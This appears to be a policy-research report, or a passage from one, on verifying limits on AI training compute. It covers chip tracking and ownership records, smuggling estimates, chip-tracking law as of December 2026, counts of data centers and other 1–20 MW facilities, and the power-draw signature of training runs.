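A search of buildings starts with a very long list, whether it uses one signal or several. Some researchers would instead follow the chips a hidden training run needs, the money that pays for them and the people who install them, which may be easier to trace than a steady electricity load. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips, partly because they share the pessimists' doubts about finding the buildings. They think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". On this view, the 26-site run depends on whether someone can get 100,000 untracked chips.

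### Why the list of chip makers is short

Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips use. A verifier could post inspectors at all of these plants and record each chip as it leaves. By comparison, a search for hidden training sites among American buildings with central chillers would start with about 180,000 candidates.

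Chips are also closer to what an agreement restricts. If a treaty made states declare every data center above 5 megawatts, the list would include those that run their classified networks, and a government might refuse to let inspectors in. Inspectors who got in would mostly check whether the building held AI chips.

To track chips, a verifier first establishes where each one is, either at the factory or by checking owners' declarations, and then makes sure it stays there. In the less technical of two methods that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to show that none leave. This works with today's chips but requires physical access to every site.

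In the technical version, a chip's response time shows roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers can narrow the area, but network delays make the result closer to identifying a country than a street address. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage, because owners may accept a check that reveals only a general location. But a general location can't replace a search for the building. The method is most useful for showing that a chip has moved abroad or stopped answering, and it works only if the key is secure.

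Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data centers as well as chips. They think watching data centers may even be enough for a regulator in its own country, where violators have fewer resources than a state.

### What the ownership records cover

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the best public record of who has the chips. It estimates total sales from chip makers' accounts and divides them among buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 figures, 15.7 million chips traced out of 20.2 million, come from this record and are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, "roughly 25%" of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is lower, because one new chip can count as several H100s.

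Ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding over 70% of the total. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough computing for frontier models, even if they spread it over many sites. A government could therefore follow these companies' purchases fairly easily.

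The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 45 runs like the example, but most are probably not hidden. About 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to various smaller owners. Epoch AI thinks "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this category. The category also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and national computing projects in countries such as Canada and France. A verifier could ask most of these owners for an inventory.

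Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for. That would be plenty for a training run that broke a limit of 10^26 operations, but not enough for a secret project to match the largest companies if they were still training. Google alone has about five times as much computing power.

The public record is too imprecise to show whether 100,000 chips are missing, because that is only 0.5% of the total. Epoch AI calculates the "other" category by subtracting the chips of owners it can identify, so any mistake in those owners' counts changes the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in subtracting Oracle's chips that had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the example run. A regulator with serial numbers and sales contracts could do much better than researchers who work from company revenues, but it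 would still need a very accurate count.

Knowing the owner also doesn't tell a verifier where the chips are or who is using them. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. This matters less when the owner will open its records. If the owner is helping the violator, knowing who it is may not make its chips any easier to find.

### Purchases and people

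In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assesses several ways to detect a training run dispersed across sites. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the proposed treaty to monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. His ratings of the four measures most relevant here are his own judgements, and no trial has tested those ratings.

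| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman thinks it would work especially well against dispersed training, which is less efficient than training in one place and therefore needs more chips. The authorities would also know that something was wrong if many registered chips stopped transmitting their location at once.

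Buying the chips leaves financial records. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, the chips for the example would cost $2.5 billion, before servers and buildings. He thinks purchases of this size are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. Financial records probably reveal less about states, partly because states can pay from secret budgets.

Whistleblower programs rely on the people who buy, install and repair the equipment. Rahman argues that every extra site needs more of these people, any of whom might report it. He wants a reward program for reporting unauthorised training, modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

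The staffing argument is weaker for 26 sites than for the networks Rahman has in mind, which have hundreds or thousands of sites. Suppose ten people at each of the 26 sites know that it holds undeclared AI chips. If each of the 260 has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 93%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 23%. The result depends mostly on how willing people are to talk, which nobody has measured for this kind of project. People who work for a state are likely to be much less willing, and he notes that a program run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another.

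A whistleblower has an easier job in one respect than a verifier reading an electricity meter. If an agreement requires owners to register all large clusters, a technician only has to report an unregistered room full of AI chips and doesn't need to know what the chips are computing.

A memory threshold would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cover clusters that have a lot of memory but fall below the treaty's limit on computing speed. Rahman estimates that a violator using very small clusters would need about five times as many of them to train a model of the same quality. The memory threshold makes no difference in the 26-site example, because each site is at about 240 times both limits and the owner would have to register it under either rule.

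Challenge inspections need a lead, which a whistleblower or a gap in the registry could supply. Rahman values these inspections because evidence found at one site may expose the others. He recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, since a training run spread across several sites can continue after losing one.

Rahman gives no measure a high rating against states, and he accepts that no single measure would stop a determined state. His earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), concludes more confidently that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. It also assumes that the parties locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement starts.

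### Chips sold before tracking began

The case for tracking is weakest for chips that already exist. According to Rahman, today's chips lack the location and licensing mechanisms he discusses, and manufacturers can add them later only to chips that already have suitable firmware. This leaves a gap for as long as the existing chips remain useful. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a verifier tracked every new chip, it would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But that search would still face all the difficulties of telling small sites from ordinary buildings.

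Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years about 11,000 H100s could do what had required 100,000. An agreement that also restricted research might slow this improvement.

Smuggling is a test of how well the purchase trail works. The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

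The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling detected, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 25% is about right, investigators miss most smuggled chips, though they have had no registry to work with.

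The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, which is coincidentally the same number as in the example. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

The table compares these pools of chips with the example run. The pools overlap, so their sizes should not be added together.

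| Pool of chips | H100-equivalents | Number of runs like the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese customers, counted as a group | 1.12 million | 11 |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 34 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's guess after further tracing | About 1 million | 10 |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 7 (3 to 16) |

Many of the chips smuggled into China may be in ordinary commercial data centers that the Chinese government could find, because the smugglers hid them from American officials and selling them is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement and cooperated, it could declare these chips, but if it were the violator, a foreign verifier would have to find them some other way.

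According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The reports suggest that the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the whole 26-site run. The records give the number and type of the missing chips but not their location, so a verifier would know how much hardware to look for but would still have to search buildings.

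### Chip-tracking law in December 2026

American law does not yet require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would be a first step. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

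In March, a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals or only periodic audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits give owners time to prepare, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

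The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

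Even with location signals, the committee's version of the bill would leave large gaps for a treaty verifier. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, and an American export law does not apply to chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said its purpose was to tell which country a chip goes to, which is much less precise than identifying the building.

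A Commerce Department rule that took effect in November deals more directly with dispersed computing. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centers that give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. The rule adds up the computing across linked data centers, so splitting it among small sites does not avoid the limit. One site in the example has about five times the limit.

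Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centers, plans to make operators disclose their chip imports and power use. A regulator with both figures could check whether a building uses about as much electricity as its declared chips should need.

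## How many facilities draw one to twenty megawatts

When the trail of chips ends at a country or a city, a verifier has to go back to searching buildings. The difficulty of that search depends on the reference population, which is every facility that a given test could confuse with a hidden training site. Nobody has counted this population. The estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on put the number of data centers above 1 megawatt anywhere from 335 to 30,000, and no public list covers the factories, hospitals and crypto mines that draw as much power. A simple calculation gives about 3,000 data centers worldwide between 1 and 20 megawatts, but that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

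### Two estimates from 2023

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts worldwide, of which 335 to 1,325 are above 10 megawatts. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals, so each has about a 30% chance of missing the true number.

The estimates are weaker for smaller sites. The estimate of about 140 sites above 100 megawatts comes from adding up the data centers that big technology companies report and checking the sum against the industry's total electricity use. The estimate of another 400 or so between 10 and 100 megawatts is based on that figure, and an industry expert said it was probably the right order of magnitude.

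For small sites, Pilz and Heim mostly had directories, whose counts differ. Statista listed just under 5,000 data centers, possibly excluding enterprise ones. Datacenters.com listed about 2,200 colocation sites, and 451 Research listed more than 8,500. Pilz and Heim assume that colocation sites make up 40% of all data centers, so the last two counts imply totals of 5,500 and 21,250.

The 40% figure is doubtful because it seems to be colocation's share of hardware, not of sites. Pilz and Heim say that most enterprise data centers are about a tenth the size of a colocation data center. If so, enterprise data centers should make up well over 60% of sites, and both scaled-up totals are too low. Pilz and Heim also expect the directories to miss many sites, especially small enterprise ones and those in China.

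### Fitting a curve between them

Neither estimate says how many data centers lie between 1 and 20 megawatts, so a verifier has to interpolate. A common assumption for sizes that vary this much is a power law, in which the number of sites above a given size falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold:

N(above x megawatts) = N(above 1 megawatt) × x^(−a)

The exponent *a* sets how quickly large sites become rare. The geometric midpoint of 10,000 and 30,000 is about 17,300, and that of 335 and 1,325 is about 670. These two points are a factor of 100 apart in size, which is enough to fix the curve:

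a = log₁₀(17,300 ÷ 670) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

N(above 1 MW) = 17,300 × 10^(−0.71) ≈ 3,400

N(above 20 MW) = 670 × 2^(−0.71) ≈ 410

The difference is about 3,000 data centers. This figure and the curve are calculated from Pilz and Heim's 2023 ranges, and they published neither. Two points can't show whether a power law is the right shape.

Different inputs give quite different estimates. The last row below uses the slope from the European Union's register of data centers, where sites above 1 megawatt are 8.3 times as common as sites above 10 megawatts, compared with about five times on the fitted curve.

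| Inputs | Above 1 MW | Above 20 MW | Between 1 and 20 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoints of both ranges | 3,400 | 410 | 3,000 |
| Low ends of both ranges | 1,800 | 200 | 1,600 |
| High ends of both ranges | 6,300 | 830 | 5,500 |
| Only 5,000 sites above 0.1 MW, as in Statista's directory | 1,800 | 490 | 1,300 |
| 540 sites above 10 MW (Pilz and Heim's central values) | 3,100 | 320 | 2,700 |
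| 670 sites above 10 MW, with the EU register's slope | 5,500 | 350 | 5,200 |

The curve predicts about 130 sites above 100 megawatts, close to Pilz and Heim's 140. This match is only a partial test of the curve, because Pilz and Heim calculated their figure for 10 to 100 megawatts from the 140.

Total electricity use is a better check, and it shows that the curve underestimates capacity. If the largest site has a capacity of 500 megawatts, the sites on the curve have a total capacity of about 46 gigawatts. Pilz and Heim estimate the industry's actual consumption at about 45 gigawatts, and data centers on average draw far less than their capacity, so real capacity in 2023 must have been much higher than 46 gigawatts. The missing capacity could be in the very largest sites, which would leave the count between 1 and 20 megawatts unchanged, or there could be more sites of every size.

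### Mostly small sites

On the fitted curve, nearly half of the 3,000 data centers are at the bottom of the range.

| Capacity | Data centers worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 MW | 1,320 |
| 2–5 MW | 990 |
| 5–10 MW | 420 |
| 10–20 MW | 260 |

Each site in the 26-site example draws 6.5 megawatts at the meter when its servers run at full power. About 900 data centers on the curve have a capacity within a factor of two of that (3.25 to 13 megawatts). A verifier who could measure capacity accurately would therefore have far fewer data centers to check than the headline figure suggests.

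Counting facilities by whole-building capacity misses small training sites inside larger buildings. No directory would list a 5-megawatt hall in a 40-megawatt colocation building as a 5-megawatt data center. Directories also differ in what they count as one facility. Pilz and Heim note that people use "data center" for both a single room in an office building and a large technology company's entire site.

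### Capacity, peak and average draw

A statement that a site "draws 5 megawatts" can refer to its rated capacity, its peak demand or its average draw. Rated capacity is the most that the equipment can supply. Peak demand is the highest load the site reached over some period, and utilities usually know it because they often charge large customers for it. Average draw is the year's energy divided by the hours in the year. Most published counts of data centers use capacity, but a verifier with electricity bills can find the average draw and sometimes the peak.

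Data centers can draw much less power than their installed capacity. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, includes averages for Germany. The average reporting site there has 2.9 megawatts of installed IT power, but its IT equipment uses 10.5 gigawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant 1.2 megawatts, or 41% of installed capacity. Including cooling and electrical losses, the site averages 1.6 megawatts at the meter.

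Pilz and Heim's figures are for capacity, including cooling. If data centers elsewhere also draw an average of 41% of their capacity, a site that averages 1 megawatt has a capacity of about 2.4 megawatts, and one that averages 20 megawatts has a capacity of about 49. On the fitted curve, about 1,600 data centers would then average between 1 and 20 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 that have a capacity in that range.

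This difference could help a verifier. If the servers at a 5-megawatt training site ran at full power all year, an ordinary German data center would need about 12 megawatts of installed IT power to use as much electricity. If the training site averaged only 70% of its IT capacity, the middle of the 60–80% range that Epoch AI estimates for AI data centers, the ordinary site would still need 8.6 megawatts. A training site's yearly electricity use would therefore place it among larger data centers, which are less common, but it wouldn't help distinguish the site from a factory.

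### The European register

The European Union requires operators to report on every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. German law sets the threshold at 300 kilowatts. In the first round, covering 2023, operators reported on 770 data centers. The table gives their sizes for the whole EU and for Germany, which supplied 44% of the reports.

| Installed IT power | EU | Germany |
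| --- | --- | --- |
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 57 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 64 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 103 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 75 |
| Above 10 MW | 55 | 22 |
| Not stated | 72 | 14 |
| Total | 770 | 335 |

The register contained 402 data centers with 1 to 10 megawatts of IT power. It doesn't show how many had between 10 and 20 megawatts, because its top class has no upper limit. Each site in the example would fall in the 2 to 10 megawatt class, which contains the most data centers.

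The numbers are smaller when measured by average draw. The median reporting site uses about 8 gigawatt-hours a year, which averages out to 0.9 megawatts, so more than half of the sites in the register draw less than 1 megawatt on average.

### What the register leaves out

The Commission's technical report estimates that the EU has 2,199 data centers, so the 770 that reported make up 35%. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* gives the share as 36% of eligible data centers. Neither percentage reliably measures what share of operators obeyed the rule. The estimate of 2,199 comes largely from the directory Data Center Map, where listing is voluntary, and nobody knows how many of those sites exceed 500 kilowatts. Some of the 770 are also below that threshold. The technical report says that calculating a more accurate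 success rate was not feasible.

Germany reported 73% of its estimated data centers, France half, Ireland 15% and Sweden 7%. The dataset contains no sites for six countries, including Czechia and Romania. Some operators filed late or had technical problems, and some colocation companies could not or would not disclose their tenants' data. No member state could say how many data centers it had.

The EU would have about 1,300 data centers above 1 megawatt of IT power (457 × 2,199 ÷ 770) if the sites that didn't report were the same size as those that did, but they are probably larger on average. The sites that reported were about a third of the estimated total but used only about a fifth of the electricity. They used about 15 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the European Commission's *In focus* (2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all EU data centers used 70 terawatt-hours in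 2024.

If the 1,429 sites that did not report used all of the remaining 55 terawatt-hours, they drew an average of 4.4 megawatts each, about twice the average for reporting sites. Some of this difference may come from Ireland, which has many large cloud data centers and a low reporting rate. If so, the register is missing large sites. It would be missing small ones if part of the electricity went to the thousands of small server rooms that may exist but appear in no directory.

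### Errors in the reported figures

Operators also make mistakes on the form. The average installed IT power in the first round was 17 megawatts, but the median was 1.3, and operators reported more than 10 megawatts for only 55 sites. Two or three operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could produce an average that high. The technical report lists confusion over units as one likely cause of odd values, along with typing errors and faulty measurements.

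It also checked each site's full-load hours, which are its yearly energy use divided by its installed power. A site running at capacity all year would have 8,760. Nearly a third of the sites failed this check, typically with fewer than 50 hours or with more hours than there are in a year. A verifier would want this figure because a training site would be expected to have a high one, but it is among the least reliable in the register.

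The technical report lists 608 sites above 500 kilowatts in its table by country, but its size classes add up to 597. The difference of 11 sites hardly affects a rough count, but it would matter a good deal to someone looking for 26 buildings.

Later rounds have not solved these problems. The Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) reports that the Netherlands published data for 104 sites in the second round, 24 more than in the first. Energy use is missing for more than a quarter of these sites, which have almost half of the floor space. Other counts of Dutch data centers are 184 (the national industry association), 194 (Data Center Map) and 289 (the directory Cloudscene). The highest of these three counts exceeds the lowest by more than half, even though the Netherlands is small and well-connected, so global totals are unlikely to be more reliable.

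A year later, the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round. The European Commission's public dashboard shows only aggregates. A regulator with access to the individual reports could use them as a list of sites to exclude, but a foreign verifier would not have that access.

### Gigawatts instead of sites

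Estimates of total capacity disagree even more than the counts. *European Data Centres Figures Q2 2026* (2026), by the property consultancy CBRE, forecasts that the European market will reach 13 gigawatts by the end of the year. That figure covers Europe, not just the EU, and may leave out ordinary enterprise data centers, because CBRE mentions only colocation and the cloud companies' own sites.

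Eunews (2026) cites a far higher figure from Data Center Map, which lists almost 2,800 data centers in the EU with an installed capacity of more than 50.5 gigawatts. That would average 18 megawatts per site. The total probably includes planned buildings or the final size of campuses still under construction, because EU data centers used only 70 terawatt-hours in 2024. This is an average of 8 gigawatts, or 16% of the listed capacity, compared with 41% for IT equipment in Germany.

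The number of sites in the directory is more plausible, but it isn't stable either. It is 27% higher than the 2,199 in the Commission's technical report, which used the same directory among other sources. New construction explains some of the increase, but some may come from more complete listings, so the directory's growth is poor evidence of how fast the actual number of sites is growing.

### Britain's two thresholds

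A planned British cybersecurity law would cover colocation data centers with more than 1 megawatt of rated IT load and enterprise data centers with 10 megawatts or more, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Morgan Lewis' *New UK Cybersecurity Measures for Data Centers and Managed Service Providers* (2025) reports that the government expects the law to cover about 182 colocation sites run by 64 operators, and far fewer enterprise sites.

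The 182 is one of the better counts because it uses a clear minimum size and a clear measure. However, it includes sites above 20 megawatts and leaves out every enterprise data center between 1 and 10 megawatts. The UK government explains that operators above the thresholds would have to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that ran one of the example's 5-megawatt sites for its own use would not have to notify Ofcom, but it would have to report the same site in the EU.

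The British and European counts provide a check on the fitted curve, which gives 3,400 data centers above 1 megawatt worldwide. Pilz and Heim think that about a quarter of the world's data centers are in Europe, which would be 850 of the 3,400. The EU register and the British estimate add up to 639 without any correction for missing sites, and to nearly 1,500 after scaling up the register. Since 850 is closer to the lower total, the true number for Europe, at least, is more likely to be above 850 than below it.

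### No register in the United States

The United States has no national register of data centers, but it probably has more than any other country, about a third of the world total by Pilz and Heim's estimate. If there are 3,000 data centers between 1 and 20 megawatts worldwide and the same share applies, about 1,000 of them would be in the United States.

In March, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), the federal agency for energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot surveys of data center operators, covering Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia with Washington, DC. EIA identified 196 companies that run data centers in these areas, but its announcement does not include a count of their facilities. It asks each company about at least one data center in its region. A company with a dozen sites could answer for only one of them, so the pilots may describe only a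 couple of hundred buildings.

The questions in EIA's pilots would suit a verifier quite well. They cover electricity consumption, energy sources, power the site generates for itself, servers, cooling and the site's characteristics. In a later letter to Congress, EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey and promised a second set in at least three more states.

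EIA does not appear to have begun the mandatory survey, and results are unlikely for some time. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), EIA said it plans to develop the survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires public notice and comment before a federal agency can send out a new questionnaire. The Institute for Energy Research, citing *Wired*, reported that both sets of pilots would finish by late September 2026 and that EIA would then start developing the mandatory version.

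### Why electricity totals don't give a site count

The best-known estimate of American data center electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity use. The researchers started from shipments of servers, AI chips and other equipment, estimated how long each type stays in use and how much power it draws, then added cooling and electrical losses.

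That is an average draw of about 22 gigawatts. The national total would be the same with 4,400 sites averaging 5 megawatts or 220 averaging 100. Smith and colleagues use some information on facility types and locations, but shipment data give the number of machines rather than the number of buildings that hold them.

For the same reason, the model could include a hidden training run without revealing it. If the example's chips came through ordinary sales channels, they would be in the shipment data. All 26 sites together would draw 169 megawatts, less than 1% of the 2024 total. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2030, which ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours.

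The 2023 counts are quickly becoming outdated. The forecast's central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, more than three times the 2024 figure. Much of that growth will be in very large campuses, but some will be in sites of a few megawatts.

### Crypto mines

The 137 cryptocurrency mines on EIA's 2024 list have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That average is well above 20 megawatts, but a few very large mines could be raising it. Many of the 137 might still be below 20 megawatts, but the total doesn't show how many.

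The list is also a minimum, because it includes only mines that EIA could identify, and small mines are the easiest to miss. The 10,275 megawatts is capacity, and some miners switch off when electricity is expensive, so their average draw is lower. Even so, there are at most 137 known mines between 1 and 20 megawatts, compared with perhaps 1,000 American data centers.

### Factories, hospitals and campuses

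American factories in this range probably far outnumber data centers. American industry uses very roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 115 gigawatts. If between a quarter and a half of this goes to sites that average 1 to 20 megawatts, and a typical one averages 4, there are about 7,000 to 14,000 of them. Both assumptions are guesses, but even a share of a tenth would mean nearly 3,000 such factories, several times the estimate for American data centers.

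Commercial customers together draw about 160 gigawatts on average, or 138 without data centers. Most shops and offices draw far less than 1 megawatt each. If 5% to 15% of the 138 gigawatts goes to customers that draw between 1 and 20 megawatts, and these customers average 2.5 megawatts each, there are about 3,000 to 8,000 of them.

Hospitals are probably the largest recognisable group. The United States has about 6,000, and a hospital needs around 300,000 square feet to average 1 megawatt. Many big-city hospitals are larger than that and small rural ones are much smaller, so a reasonable guess is that 2,000 average at least 1 megawatt. Perhaps several hundred university campuses also draw this much, and some of them generate part of their own power.

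Cold stores and telephone exchanges are known as steady loads, but most average less than 1 megawatt. A cold store uses very roughly 25 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, so it needs about 350,000 square feet to average 1 megawatt, and most are smaller. The country has thousands of telephone exchanges, but a typical one draws well under a megawatt. Only the biggest switching and network buildings in large cities would belong in the count.

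Together these guesses come to 10,000 to 20,000 American factories, hospitals and other large customers that draw one to twenty megawatts on average. The figure of 1,000 American data centers is based on capacity. Only about 500 data centers would fall in that range by average draw, so other customers would outnumber them by at least 20 to one.

Excluding every customer that isn't a data center would remove most of the facilities on the list. A verifier doesn't need to examine each of these customers, since a working hospital, for example, is easy to rule out. The data centers are fewer but may well take more effort per building.

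### New sites since 2023

The 2023 figures are too low for the number of sites today. Pilz and Heim expected the data center market to grow by about 10% a year. If the number of sites grew at that rate, 3,000 would have become about 4,000 by mid-2026. The market has grown faster than that in places, and CBRE expects European capacity to rise 20% in 2026. But capacity can grow much faster than the number of sites when new buildings are larger than old ones.

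New AI sites of 5 to 20 megawatts will give a verifier more facilities to check. Companies want some of their inference capacity close to users, and sites of this size can connect to the grid in places that could not supply a gigawatt. The fitted curve implies about 680 data centers between 5 and 20 megawatts worldwide, so every 100 new ones would raise that number by about 15%.

These sites would also be the hardest to tell from a hidden training site, because they hold the same chips. CBRE reports that new contracts for AI capacity in European colocation centers more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026. It doesn't say how large each contract was or how many were for inference.

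The table lists each count and the measure it uses. The ranges in brackets come from varying the inputs and are not confidence intervals.

| Population | Count | Date | Measure | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers worldwide above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 2023 | Capacity, including cooling | Moderate |
| Data centers worldwide, 1–20 MW | About 3,000 (1,300–5,500) | 2023 | Capacity, including cooling | Low |
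| The same, by electricity used | About 1,600 | 2023 | Average draw | Low |
| EU data centers in the register, 1–10 MW | 402 | 2023 | Installed IT power | Good as a minimum, poor as a total |
| UK colocation sites above 1 MW | About 182 | 2025 | Rated IT load | Moderate; excludes enterprise sites |
| US data centers, 1–20 MW | About 1,000 | 2023 | Capacity, including cooling | Very low |
| Companies in EIA's pilot surveys | 196 | March 2026 | Companies, not sites | High, but not a count of facilities |
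| Known US crypto mines of all sizes | 137 | 2024 | Sites, with 10,275 MW of capacity | Moderate as a minimum |
| US factories, hospitals and other large customers, 1–20 MW | 10,000–20,000 | Mid-2020s | Average draw | Very low |

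## How the electrical load of training differs from other loads

Well over 10,000 American factories, hospitals and other large customers probably draw as much power as a small training site. Electricity records could rule out some of them, because they show when a building uses power as well as how much. Training has an unusual load pattern, but its most unusual feature lasts about a second, and most utility meters average power use over 15 minutes or more.

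### Chips that wait for one another

In ordinary training, the chips wait after each batch until all of them have combined their gradients. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and far less while it waits. Thousands of chips do this in step, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls. In most buildings the machines run independently, and some start as others stop, so the total load is smoother.

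In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia publish power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. They report that power falls from near the maximum to near idle at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). In extreme cases, a single data center's load can swing by tens of megawatts.

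*EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of one H100 falls by 80% almost instantly when it switches from computing to waiting, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. That estimate counts only the chips, at 700 watts each at full power, and not the rest of the server. At the same rate, the 3,850 chips at one site in the 26-site example would draw 2.7 megawatts while computing. Their draw would fall by 2.2 megawatts while waiting, which would cut the site's IT load from 5 megawatts to about 2.8.

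Other estimates of the drop are smaller. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses about 30%, or 1.5 megawatts at the example site. This figure comes from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), where computing takes 55–80% of each cycle. A smaller drop is plausible for a whole site, because fans and memory keep running and engineers try to overlap communication with computing. Choukse and colleagues say most jobs still have a substantial wait at the end of each step.

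Estimates of how long the dips last differ even more. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a few milliseconds. But if computing takes up 55–80% of a cycle and there are 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, the dips last roughly 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, which is much easier to record. Public measurements could settle this, but few exist. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of real-world data and instead uses three typical shapes: brief dips, bursts separated by short idle periods, and a square wave.

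Grid engineers study these swings because, at certain frequencies, they can make generators and long transmission lines oscillate. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida disturbed the grid with power swings of about 200 megawatts until operators took it offline. The swing at one example site would be about a hundredth of that, so a utility has little reason of its own to install fast monitoring there. Equipment and software that site operators install to protect the grid also smooth the swings, which disappeared at the 100-megawatt-scale cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026).

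### Restarts, seasons and the end of a run

Training also stops for longer periods, such as when operators save a copy of the model to storage (a checkpoint), which they do regularly so that they can resume from it if hardware fails. Slowdowns are common too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites research on production clusters in which overheating chips and congested networks slowed jobs by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

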